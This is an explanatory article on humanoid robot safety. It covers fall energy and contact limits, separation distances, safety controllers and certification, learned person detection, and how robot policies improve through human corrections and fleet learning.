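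Most of this energy would not enter a person's body. Some would go into the floor, some would bend the robot, and only an arm may hit a bystander. But the limit for a brief blow to the chest is 1.6 J, which is just 0.6% of the energy from NEO's fall and 0.15% of the energy from Digit 5's. If NEO toppled like a stiff pole hinged at the feet, its head would be moving at nearly 4 m/s halfway down and about 7 m/s when it reached the floor.

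The allowance marks the start of pain, so a fall that exceeds it many times over would not necessarily cause serious injury. Injury takes more energy, but nobody knows exactly how much. Zanella and colleagues explain that the existing injury thresholds come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. These sources help with broken skulls and torn necks but are little help with the milder injuries between pain and those severe injuries.

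A robot that falls on someone also remains dangerous after the impact, because its weight keeps pressing on them and it can't get up without power. Digit 5 weighs about 1,270 N. A quarter of that on someone's chest would be more than twice the 140 N limit for sustained contact. A quarter of NEO's weight is about 74 N, which is below the limit for an adult.

A robot can release more energy than the table shows. A 25 kg box carried at a height of one metre adds nearly 250 J, so a fully loaded NEO would release about twice as much as an empty one. Forward motion also adds energy. At its listed top running speed of 6.2 m/s, NEO would have 580 J of kinetic energy, more than twice what it releases by falling over, and it is hard to see why a household robot should ever be allowed to run.

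### Brooks's three metres

Rodney Brooks, who led a humanoid research group at MIT and later sold thousands of factory robots, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that full-size walking robots are not yet safe to stand beside because of how they balance. A person's tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next. Current humanoids are stiffer and correct a stumble by using powerful motors to pump energy into the legs. The legs push that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds, but if the correction fails, the robot falls with its metal legs already moving fast, and they hit anything in their path.

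Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks concludes that keeping it balanced also takes eight times as much energy. In practice, the legs would have to more than double in thickness, because their strength grows only with their cross-section. Many people have felt quite safe standing next to a half-size humanoid, but Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-size one while it walks.

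Brooks's scaling understates the danger of a fall. He gets the factor of eight for a robot twice as tall from force, which grows with the cube of height at a given acceleration. But energy is force times distance, and a robot twice as tall also falls twice as far, so the energy of a fall grows with the fourth power of height. Doubling the height makes the energy sixteen times as large, and a 50% increase makes it about five times as large, rather than Brooks's 3.4. His factor of eight is right only for limbs that swing at the same speed in both robots.

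This holds only for enlarged copies of the same design, which companies don't build. A copy of Sprout at NEO's height would weigh nearly 90 kg and release six times as much energy in a fall as the original. NEO weighs 30 kg and releases about twice as much as Sprout. Brooks is right that nobody should judge a large humanoid by how a small one feels, but designers have some control over how much a robot of a given height weighs.

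Brooks gives no calculation for the 3 metres, but it is a sensible rule of thumb. Atlas has a reach of 2.3 m, so if it toppled with its arms stretched out it could hit someone about that far from its feet, and the remaining 70 cm allows for a stumbling step. Brooks once stood far too close to a Digit when it fell. He also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots.

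One reader of Brooks's post proposed that the robot cut its motors as soon as it detects a fall, instead of flailing. Brooks replied that the limbs are already moving by then and will keep moving, like a falling axe. Another reader, writing on Agility's behalf, said that early Digits had fibreglass springs in their legs and that newer ones use their motors to imitate the springs. That may reduce the energy added to a stumble, but it doesn't change the energy released by the robot's weight.

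### Lighter, softer, and better at falling

Low weight helps in every kind of accident, and NEO's tendon drives help in a collision. 1X says the drives have low inertia and are easy to push back by hand, which lowers m_R in the contact model when the arm hits someone. A forearm with an assumed effective mass of 1 kg could hit an adult's chest at 1.8 m/s and stay within the limit. NEO's hands can move at up to 8 m/s, though, so their speed near people would still need a cap. The tendons do little to reduce the harm from a fall, because the torso and battery come down with the arms.

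1X lists a head injury criterion below 250 for NEO, a crash-testing score that combines how hard a blow accelerates the head with how long the acceleration lasts. A low score is encouraging, but it means little unless we know which part of the robot hit the head, at what speed, and whether the robot was falling.

NEO has a soft covering, which The Robot Report describes as a 3D polymer lattice. It acts as a second spring in front of the person's tissue. If the covering is as soft as the chest, the combined stiffness halves and the permitted speed rises by about 40%, at least until the covering is fully compressed.

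In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered parts of a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is flexible in normal use but stiffens within a millisecond when struck. They dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto a force sensor, and a 12 mm layer of the material cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kN. They also pushed the robot over onto pressure-sensitive film and had its arm strike a punching bag, with and without padding. The padding cut the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 MPa and on the bag from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa.

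These are large reductions, but the padded arm still hit hard. The chest limit for a brief blow is 280 N, which is 2.8 MPa when spread over one square centimetre. The padded arm's peak pressure was nearly three times that, although it covered a small area and was measured on a punching bag, not a chest. Wang and colleagues did not measure what a fall would do to a person, and they note that the padding may weaken with age, heat or damp. Some of them work for EngineAI, a company that makes humanoids.

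The padding also helps with testing. The robot broke after one or two hard falls without it, but survived more than thirty with it and kept working. A developer can therefore make a padded robot fall repeatedly on purpose and learn how it lands before anyone stands next to it.

According to the blog Failure First, a dismissed Figure employee alleges that internal tests of the company's robots measured forces more than twice those needed to break an adult's skull. Figure denies the allegations, which remain unproven. Published impact tests would be stronger evidence than either side's word.

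Other researchers train the robot to fall better. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a policy that takes over when a fall is unavoidable, pulls in the legs to lower the hips and turns the body so that an arm takes the impact. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, it cut the peak contact force by 68% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. The researchers also tried it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision, so that a robot pushed towards a staircase can reach out and catch itself. Earlier methods reviewed in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) steer the fall so that a sturdier part of the body lands first.

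All of this work mainly protects the robot, and some of it can put bystanders at risk. An outstretched arm spares the head and hands but also widens the area in which the robot can hit someone. Futurism reported that in February 2026 a G1 struggling to stay up or get back on its feet bloodied the nose of a man who had tried to catch it. A policy could learn to fall away from people if its training penalised landing on them, but it would need information about where they are. In a narrow corridor, there may be no good direction to fall.

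Neura plans to have its 80 kg humanoid collapse onto itself, which endangers a smaller area than toppling over. The collapse would still release roughly 670 J if the robot's centre of mass dropped as far as NEO's. The joints can absorb some of that energy if they still work, but a person being helped out of bed would be where the robot lands. Dexmate's wheeled base is a more convincing solution for work on level floors, although a wheeled robot can still run into people, so the contact limits apply to it too.

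### What a gentler robot can't do

Making Sprout gentle restricts what it can lift. Fauna limits the force at Sprout's fingertips to 12 N. With ordinary friction, two fingertips pressing that hard can hold a little over a kilogram, which is enough for a toy but too little for a full saucepan. Atlas can lift 50 kg for a moment and carry 30 kg for longer, but it needs a 90 kg body and strong motors to do so.

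Some of that weight is useful as a counterweight. If NEO holds 25 kg at 30 cm in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by about 14 cm, and NEO has to lean back to keep that centre over its feet. Digit 5, carrying its maximum load at the same distance, has to correct for only 4 or 5 cm. A light robot near its load limit therefore has less room for error, and Fortune noted that NEO sometimes falls over anyway.

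The robot's design therefore settles part of the staging before deployment. A company can add padding later, but it can't take 100 kg off Digit 5. The force limits already rule out contact at walking speed for both robots, at least without padding, so any stage that involves touching people requires slow movement. Weight matters much more for falls. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* considers a falling robot of 30 kg or more able to injure people, and says the severity may be low only in controlled places with protective footwear, no children and no stairs. NEO weighs 30 kg, and the homes it is meant for often have both children and stairs.

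The maker of a heavier robot has to keep people far enough away that it can't fall on them, or show that it almost never falls near them.

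## Detecting people and reaching a safe posture in time

To keep people out of reach of a fall, a robot first has to detect them. Suppose Digit 5 is walking down a warehouse aisle at 1 m/s when a worker rounds a corner 5 m ahead and comes towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot's computer needs several camera images to find her, classify her as a person and estimate her position. A separate safety controller then compares her distance with the robot's stopping distance. If there is plenty of room, the robot can step aside. Otherwise it has to stop, and preferably sit down.

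Agility has not published how long any of this takes, so this example assumes 0.3 seconds to register the worker and react, one second to stop in two steps, and two more seconds to sit. If she keeps walking, the gap is 4.2 m when the robot starts to slow and 2.1 m when it stands still. She reaches it 1.3 seconds later, while it is still lowering itself to the floor. An attentive worker would stop or walk round it, but a safety calculation can't be based on that.

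### How much room a robot needs

The protective separation distance, S, is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, which also contains the force limits for collaborative arms, calculates it from the movements of both:

S = v_H(T_R + T_S) + v_R·T_R + B + C + Z

Here v_H is the person's speed and v_R is the robot's speed towards them. T_R is the reaction time, from the person's appearance to the start of braking, and T_S is the stopping time. B is how far the robot travels while stopping. C allows for intrusion, such as an arm stretched out ahead of the body, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

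Machine-safety standards usually assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. A wheeled robot moving at 1 m/s that reacts in 0.3 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.5 seconds travels 0.3 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking. A person walking towards it covers 1.28 m in those 0.8 seconds. With another 0.2 m each for intrusion and sensor error, the robot needs about 2.2 m of separation from the person.

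A walking biped can't brake like this. If it froze mid-stride, its body would carry on over the front foot and it would fall, so it has to take at least one more step to stop. The table assumes that each step takes half a second and that the robot slows at a steady rate. The other values stay the same.

| Robot at 1 m/s | Stopping time | Travel while stopping | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
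| Wheeled | 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 2.2 m |
| Biped, one extra step | 1.0 s | 0.5 m | 3.3 m |
| Biped, two extra steps | 1.5 s | 0.75 m | 4.3 m |
| Biped, one extra step, then sits down | 3.0 s | 0.5 m | 6.5 m |

Each extra step adds 1.05 m to the distance needed, and the person's own walking accounts for 0.8 m of that. Slowing to 0.5 m/s reduces the distance to just under 2 m for a biped that can stop within a single step. A robot approaching a blind corner should therefore slow down before anyone appears, because at 1 m/s it cannot stop in time if it first detects a person 2 m away.

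At these distances, a robot without a barrier may need more clear floor than one in a workcell, at least on the sides it might move towards. A circle with a radius of 3.3 m covers 34 m², while the workcell walls that Daniel Diez of Agility described as "10-by-20" enclose about 19 m² if he meant feet. However, people can still use the floor around a robot without a barrier, and the robot interrupts its work when they do.

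The formula also has no term for falling. It treats a stopped robot as safe, which is reasonable for a bolted arm but not for a 129 kg robot balancing on two feet. Sitting down removes about two thirds of the energy of a possible fall, so for a biped it makes sense to calculate the separation distance needed until the robot is seated. To keep the worker out of reach if the robot topples before then, an engineer could add Digit 5's height of 1.8 m, for a total of 8.3 m. Few warehouse aisles have that much clear view at every junction.

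### Stopping without falling

A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and a Category 1 stop cuts it only after the machine has come to rest. A Category 2 stop brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on. A humanoid that pauses to let somebody pass needs something like Category 2, because it can't stand without power.

A robot that is still standing when a Category 1 stop cuts its power will fall, so the stop has to end in a posture the robot can hold without power, most obviously sitting. Staff also need to know that the robot will keep moving briefly after they press the emergency button. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) describes Digit's button as halting all movement immediately. According to heise online, pressing it starts a controlled stop, which is more plausible for a biped.

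Agility keeps the safety controller separate from the software that plans and performs Digit's work for two reasons. A fault in the main software should not also disable the protection against it, and engineers can check a short program with fixed rules, such as "stop if a person is closer than 3.3 m", far more thoroughly than a neural network. The controller can stop the robot whatever movement the policy proposes. Safety filters, which alter a policy's individual actions, may prevent some of these stops but are a separate measure.

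The signals between the parts need protection as well. The Robot Report noted that the earlier Digit uses a protocol called FailSafe over EtherCAT to carry emergency-stop signals and sensor readings. Such protocols attach a check value to each message and set a time limit for its arrival, so a damaged cable triggers a stop.

A safety controller is harder to separate from the robot's other software in a biped than in a factory arm. It can stop an arm by cutting its power and applying brakes. It can signal a humanoid to stop, but the robot still needs working balance software to take its last steps and sit down. If that software is faulty, the controller may only be able to cut the power, which makes the robot fall. Agility Robotics does not explain what keeps Digit upright if a software bug affects walking.

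### Digit 5's responses

Digit 5 responds to people mainly by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to an Agility press release quoted by Pearl (2026) in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*. The robot gives visual and audible signals when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal. Peggy Johnson of Agility told McKinsey that it also powers off parts of itself near people. Powering off the arms while the legs keep balancing would reduce the danger from a blow without causing a fall.

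Each response has a drawback. Stepping aside interrupts the work least, but the robot keeps moving, and the person may step the same way. Standing still is easier for people to predict, but the robot could still fall. Sitting reduces that risk but takes time, blocks the aisle, and needs clear space underneath and behind the robot. If the robot sat down every time somebody came within 6.5 m, it would get little done in a busy warehouse. Agility has not published the distances at which Digit 5 switches from one response to another, or how long it takes to sit and get up.

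The company is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that FORT Robotics will supply a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, along with systems that help Digit detect people beyond the reach of its own sensors. The pendant suits problems that develop slowly, such as a robot wandering off its route. It would hardly help at the corner, because the worker and the robot get 2.6 m closer every second the manager takes to react.

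Melonee Wise, then at Agility, said in 2025 that no humanoid was yet cooperatively safe. Tech Briefs reported that she listed detecting people, defining safety zones and choosing safety responses among seven challenges to solve before humanoids could leave the workcell. Johnson has since said of cooperative safety, "We have solved it." She may be right about the design, but Agility has released no test results that would let outsiders check.

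### NVIDIA Halos and cameras in the building

Agility runs Digit 5's person detection on IGX Thor, an industrial computer from NVIDIA. IGX Thor is part of Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software that NVIDIA adapted from its work on self-driving cars. One part of the IGX Thor chip, the "safety island", has its own power, clock and connections, isolated from the processors that run AI. The whole chip has more than 22,000 built-in mechanisms for detecting hardware faults. The operating system, Halos Core, can run AI programs and safety-critical programs in separate virtual machines, so that a crash in one doesn't stop the other.

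Halos also includes a design for what NVIDIA calls outside-in safety, which uses cameras mounted in the building. In the corner example, a ceiling camera could pick up the worker while a shelf still hides her from the robot. The system works in four steps:

1. A perception program tracks people and vehicles across the camera images and reports events, such as someone entering a marked area.
2. A monitor looks for conditions that make the reports unreliable, including a blocked camera, a lost connection, dim light, or images unlike those used for training.
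3. An integrator combines reports from several cameras. It passes on only those that meet a high confidence threshold and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A decision program on the safety island tells the robot to stop or change speed, or temporarily switches off some of its onboard safety limits.

NVIDIA's worked example for the last option is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. Inside the trailer, the forklift's own sensors misidentify the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. When the building cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions and lets it work at full speed. If a worker enters or the monitor detects degraded images, the system turns those functions back on.

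This helps productivity but reduces protection, because a worker whom the cameras miss has nothing else to protect her while the onboard functions are muted. The integrator's confidence threshold also needs care. A high threshold makes sense for reports that a worker has left, but a doubtful or late report that one has entered should make the robot more cautious, and discarding it could make the robot less so. Developers can avoid this problem by customising the logic. Around humanoids, it would be safer to use building cameras only for additional slowing and stopping until the robot's own detection has a track record.

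Using cameras in the building also adds delay, and every tenth of a second spent sending and combining images adds 0.26 m to the separation distance in the example. NVIDIA gives no figure for the total delay. It is unclear whether Digit 5 will use this camera software, since techAU names only IGX Thor and Halos Core as parts of the robot.

### What has a certificate and what is still planned

Descriptions of Halos mix finished approvals with intentions. The table separates them, as of autumn 2026, and adds Agility's robots.

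| Item | Status | What it means for detecting people |
|---|---|---|
| Halos Core | Has certification to automotive safety standards; robot developers have early access | Covers the operating system, not the detector that runs on it |
| IGX Thor's safety island | NVIDIA describes it as capable of SIL 3 | Suitable hardware for safety decisions |
| Forklift and trailer example | TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, has inspected the safety concept | Concerns a forklift with building cameras |
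| Safety controller in the earlier Digit | Provides functions at PL d, according to Agility | None; this Digit works behind barriers |
| Digit 5's person detection | NVIDIA's inspection lab is involved; final certification is still ahead | The approval that matters most here |
| CE mark for Digit 5 | Agility expects it | Needed for sale in the EU |

SIL 3 is a grade for safety functions that allows at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours. "Capable" means that a developer can use the part in a SIL 3 system if the rest of the system also qualifies. NVIDIA's inspection lab is accredited to check whether customers have integrated the company's products correctly, but an outside agency has to issue the final certificate.

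Pearl mentions that in November 2025 an earlier Digit apparently passed a safety inspection that Agility called "OSHA-recognized", after the US workplace safety agency. The inspection is some evidence about the machine and its emergency stop, but it doesn't show whether Digit 5 will detect a worker at a corner.

### Why PL d does not fit a learned detector

Performance level d, or PL d, allows a safety function between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from working when needed. Engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of switches, relays and circuits, and from the share of their faults that the system detects. They often fit two channels so that one broken part doesn't disable the function. For ordinary software, the standard requires a disciplined development process instead, because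 software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate.

Even at this grade, failures are not negligible in a large fleet. If the 500 robots in Koetsier's headline each work 20 hours a day, they run for 3.65 million hours a year, and a function at PL d would fail dangerously between once every three years and almost four times a year across the fleet. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, as long as a self-check or a technician finds the fault before a person gets in the way.

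PL d works well for a conventional safety laser scanner, which measures distance and stops the machine when anything comes too close, whatever it is. A humanoid that picks up bins can't use that rule, because it would stop at every bin. Its software has to distinguish people from objects, and learned vision is the practical way to do that.

A learned detector can miss a person even when all the robot's hardware is working. Suppose a robot meets 20 people an hour and its detector fails to detect one in 10,000 in time to stop. That would be impressive for a vision system, but it amounts to one miss every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the highest rate PL d allows. To meet that limit, the detector could miss at most one person in 20 million.

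A detector that misses a person in one camera image will probably miss them in the next few, because the cause is often still there. A worker half hidden by a pallet, for example, is half hidden in ten consecutive images. Developers therefore can't treat the many pictures a camera takes each second as independent chances to detect someone. For a detector that misses 1% of people in any single image, that assumption would put the chance of ten misses in a row at one in a hundred billion billion, which is far too low. A second copy of the same network would not help much, because it would make the same mistake. A different kind of sensor offers more, since a worker whose clothes match the background in a camera image still reflects a laser beam. Agility says that Digit 5 uses several sensor technologies, which is the right approach, but the gain depends on how often they all fail on the same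 person.

A PL d controller doesn't make the whole chain a PL d function. The controller may respond to stop signals almost without fail, but it can't protect a worker if the detector never sends one. Agility Robotics accepts that AI needs its own evidence. It wants developers to measure the models' performance, detect their failures, and keep monitoring them after deployment. It is also helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, an unfinished technical specification on AI in safety functions.

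### People who are hard to detect

An average detection rate can hide the cases that matter most. Cameras in the building could help detect a worker behind a corner, but a humanoid's own load also creates blind spots. Suppose its camera is 1.7 m above the floor and it carries a bin whose far edge is 0.6 m in front of the camera and 1.2 m high. The bin blocks the camera's view of the floor out to about 2 m ahead, and of anything below 0.8 m out to about 1.1 m. Somebody kneeling to pick up a dropped label could be in that space. Sensors lower on the body would solve this if they have a clear view past the arms and legs.

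Crouching people can be hard to detect even in plain view. They don't have the upright outline that probably dominates pictures of people at work, and they may keep still, so software that uses movement to separate people from the background has less information. They are also slow to get out of the way, and their heads are level with the robot's knees. If someone is crouching behind the robot, it could be wrong for the robot to respond by sitting down.

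The detector may not recognise someone carrying a large box as a person, because the box hides much of their body. The box also blocks their view, so they are less likely to step aside. The intrusion allowance has to include the load. If a person is pushing a cart that sticks out one metre in front of them, the robot needs to keep an extra metre away, or it will hit the cart and perhaps push it back into them.

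Children rarely enter warehouses, so a detector that works well on trained adults may have little evidence to support its use in homes. Children are small, and the assumed speed of 1.6 m/s is too slow for a child who runs. If the child runs at 3 m/s, the distance needed by a biped that stops with one extra step grows from 3.3 to 5.1 m, which is longer than many living rooms. A home robot walking at the speed assumed in this calculation would have to stop almost whenever a child was in the room. Keeping a distance therefore can't be the main protection in homes, and the robot has to be light and slow enough for contact to be tolerable.

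NVIDIA's monitor for unusual images addresses only part of this problem. It should react when steam covers a lens or a light goes out. But it may not react when the person detector misses a worker crouching beside a pallet in a sharp, well-lit picture of an aisle, because the picture as a whole may look normal.

Such misses are also hard to count in operation, because a robot that fails to detect a person in an aisle would log the aisle as empty. To find out how often this happens, engineers need a second source, such as building cameras or staged tests in which they know where everyone is. They could use dummies for the dangerous trials and vary the posture, clothing, lighting and load.

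No such results are public for Digit 5. Neither Agility's account of its safety design nor NVIDIA's description of Halos gives a detection range, miss rate, reaction time or stopping distance. Agility's principles for AI safety include communicating the remaining risks. Customers would find it most useful to know the miss rates for workers who are crouching, partly hidden or carrying loads, and the distance Digit 5 needs to stop and sit when it is carrying a full load.

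## How robots learn from operation and human correction

No test programme can cover every way a worker might crouch beside a pallet or a towel might land on a bed. Developers therefore keep training a robot's policy after the robot starts work, using recordings of what it did on the job.

Suppose a humanoid folds towels in a hotel laundry. Its policy was trained on recordings of people doing the job by teleoperation. The robot reaches for a corner and misses. A supervisor watching through its cameras takes control, picks up the corner and hands control back. The system records the images, joint angles, commands and who was in control at each moment. Somebody marks the run as a success or a failure. Engineers add this recording to the earlier ones, retrain the policy on all of them, test the new version and send it to every robot that does the same job.

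A human correction is valuable because it shows the robot how to recover from its own mistake. Someone who folds towels well rarely misses a corner, so the original recordings contain few examples of recovery.

### Why copying demonstrations fails on long tasks

A policy that only copies demonstrations learns what to do in the situations the demonstrator reached. A small error puts the robot in a slightly different situation, such as one where a towel hangs lower than in any recording. The robot's next action is then less reliable and may take it even further from the situations in the demonstrations.

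Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast a policy's mistakes can accumulate when it imitates an expert. Suppose a task consists of T decisions, and ε is the chance that the policy decides wrongly in a situation the expert would reach. If every mistake stayed isolated, the robot would make Tε mistakes on average. In the worst case, one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which the policy gets every later decision wrong too. The robot has T chances to make that first mistake, which can lead to up to T wrong decisions, so the expected total can grow as T²ε.

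At an error rate of one in 1,000, a robot making 100 decisions would average 0.1 mistakes if they stayed isolated, and about five in the worst case. Over 1,000 decisions, it would average one mistake if they stayed isolated, and about 370 in the worst case. Real robots usually do better than the worst case, because a gripper that is slightly off can often still close on the towel. But more demonstrations of perfect folding won't remove the problem, since they contain few of the situations that follow a mistake.

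### DAgger and the human takeover

Ross and his co-authors proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

1. An expert does the task, and the developer records each situation and what the expert did in it.
2. The developer trains a policy to imitate these recordings.
3. The policy does the task, and the developer records the situations it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
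4. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
5. The developer adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
6. The developer repeats steps 3 to 5, then keeps the policy that does best in validation trials.

In early rounds the expert can also choose some of the actions, because a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in situations that a better policy would never reach.

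Under certain assumptions, the expected cost of the mistakes then grows in proportion to the length of the task:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + a constant

J(π) is the expected total cost when the policy does the task, and J(π\*) is the cost when the expert does it. ε is the lowest average error that a policy of the chosen type could achieve across all the situations collected. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can soon get the task back on course. Ross and colleagues note that u could grow with T in the worst case, which would remove the advantage over plain copying.

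This condition matters for safety because it makes the guarantee weakest for the most serious mistakes. The value of u is small for a dropped towel, which a supervisor can pick up within seconds, but large for a fall onto a child, which nobody can undo. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which large neural networks do not generally have. DAgger is therefore useful for current robots, but without a mathematical guarantee.

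The original experiments included two video games, a kart racing game and Super Mario Bros. In Mario, the expert was a planning program, which could label any number of situations. A person watching a robot arm cannot easily specify the right joint movements thirty times a second without controlling the arm. It would also be reckless to let a half-trained policy keep moving a robot towards someone just to collect labels.

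HG-DAgger, which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, deals with both problems. In this human-gated (HG) method, a supervisor watches the policy work, takes over when they think it necessary, and demonstrates the correction. Sirius, developed later at the University of Texas at Austin, also uses the timing of the takeover. In training, it gives extra weight to corrections and little to the moments just before them, when the robot was probably already going wrong.

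Data from human takeovers covers only mistakes that a person can notice and correct in time. An operator has several seconds to correct a robot's poor grip on a towel, but may have less than one second to act when a walking humanoid starts to topple. Video delay leaves a remote operator even less time. The data will therefore contain many corrected grasps and hardly any prevented falls.

### π∗0.6: learning from corrections and practice

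Human corrections also have limits as a way to teach skill. They interrupt the task, vary in quality between operators, and rarely improve details such as overall speed. For these reasons, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a Californian company that develops general-purpose robot policies, combine corrections with the robot's own practice in *π∗0.6*. They used this method, called RECAP, to train a policy also named π∗0.6.

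A person marks each run as a success or a failure. In the scoring, every time step costs one point and a failed run costs a large extra penalty. A second neural network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images, which for a successful run amounts to predicting the time left. The system then judges each action by its advantage:

A = points scored over the next few steps + predicted score afterwards − predicted score before

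Suppose the value function predicts that the task will take 60 more seconds when the gripper approaches a shirt, and each second subtracts one point. Five seconds later the robot holds the collar, and the prediction has fallen to 50 seconds. The advantage is −5 − 50 + 60, or +5. If the collar slips instead and the prediction rises to 70 seconds, the advantage is −5 − 70 + 60, or −15.

RECAP labels an action positive if it scores above a threshold or is a human correction, and negative otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an input. When the robot goes back to work, its developers set the label to positive so that the policy produces the kind of action that went well. Bad runs are useful because the policy learns from them what the negative label means.

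The researchers tested it on a fixed pair of arms that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, practice more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. For box assembly, each round of practice used 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with interventions. Output fell after the first round and doubled after the second.

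RECAP can also remove a specific bad habit. The researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs, without human corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. This is encouraging for safety engineers, who will often want to remove one dangerous movement without reteaching the whole task. But a collar is easy to inspect, and the robot could practise this mistake hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

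The scoring favours speed. On the easier laundry task, success was already close to its maximum before the robot practised, but output per hour still rose considerably. Some of the gain may come from fewer wasted movements. But an arm that simply moved faster would also score better, and the score has no penalty for speed near a person, where the arm could exceed the speed at which a bump is tolerable.

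### Learning across a fleet

Robots that share a policy can all learn from one robot's mistake. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy with 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, the Chinese company where most of the researchers work. The robots restocked grocery shelves and did four longer jobs, including packing shoes and brewing tea. While the robots worked, a central computer retrained the policy on their successes, their failures and the times a human took over, and sent them a new version every 50 training steps.

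After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of new experience, the average score was 0.95 out of 1. On the long jobs it was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for a version of HG-DAgger and 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Evaluators gave half a point for a step in a long job that the robot completed imperfectly or after one retry, so 0.91 does not mean that the robot finished 91% of those jobs without help.

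*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment with up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots working at tables. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3% across five tasks. Human takeovers in the style of HG-DAgger raised it to 81.0%. The researchers then stopped collecting corrections and let the robots learn from their own runs, which brought the average to 97.3%.

In that last phase, operators only reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure. When a run failed, the system took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searched the fleet's successful runs for similar moments and trained the policy on the actions those robots had taken. If one robot jammed a plug, for instance, it could learn from another that had held the plug at the same angle and inserted it. The system never used actions from failed runs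 as examples.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data.

| Task | Robots used in the last phase | Success after human corrections | Success after learning from their own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
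| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The policies also did better than people steering the same robots, by 16.7 percentage points on average. But more experience did not always help. With only eight robots, the last phase made the policy worse than its starting point at assembling stools and packing phones, perhaps because the fleet had too few successes to learn from. On some tasks, adding robots to the takeover phase stopped helping or reduced success. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots.

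A company could therefore use supervisors most heavily at the start and let the fleet do more of the learning later. For robots near people, this would be risky if fewer people were also watching them. The robots did become more skilled, but a success rate of 98.3% means two failures in 120 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. These robots also stood at tables with trained operators, so the result does not cover walking, falling or a stranger reaching into the work area.

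Researchers have begun to use similar methods on humanoids. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to GR00T, NVIDIA's family of robot models, for humanoids in shops. It trains the value function on autonomous runs, demonstrations and corrections together. Each round of retraining starts from the original pretrained networks rather than the latest version, as Amin and colleagues also did to stop the policy drifting. Retraining can still damage abilities the robot already had, so better average performance is not enough to show that a new version is safe.

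### Expert Mode and the people in the room

1X plans to collect some of this experience in customers' homes through Expert Mode, in which a remote operator steers NEO. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the owner can set up a list of harder tasks for the operators. The Jerusalem Post reported that Børnich has admitted operators will do most of the work at first. Expert Mode would then be a main source of data in the early homes, not just an occasional backup.

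Ross's argument suggests a weakness in this arrangement. If the operator does the whole chore, the recording is another demonstration by a skilled person and will contain few of the situations that NEO gets into by itself. 1X would learn more if NEO attempted the chore and the operator took over only when something went wrong, but the operator, who is a stranger, might then have to watch the home for longer.

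The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras. Owners can mark rooms as off limits, decide when an operator may connect and for which tasks, and have people blurred in the operator's view. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that owners can end a session at any time and that NEO's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over. Two weaker sources list more safeguards. Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an anonymous catalogue entry, mentions blocked hours and the masking of private conversations, and the blog Boxmining describes the operators as vetted employees based in the United States. Børnich acknowledged that a security breach is always possible.

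Blurring someone's face doesn't hide what they are doing or that they are at home. It also works only if the software detects the person, and someone who is crouching or half hidden could be hard to detect, just as they are when the robot is trying to avoid them. Blurring can also make operation less safe, because an operator moving the robot's arm near a toddler needs to see where the child is looking and what they are about to grab. If 1X also blurs the recordings it keeps for training, they will contain less of what a robot needs to learn about people.

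Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale, in which NEO can work better the more data a household shares. That may be a fair exchange for neater laundry, but a family should not have to give up more privacy for safety, such as having the robot avoid their children.

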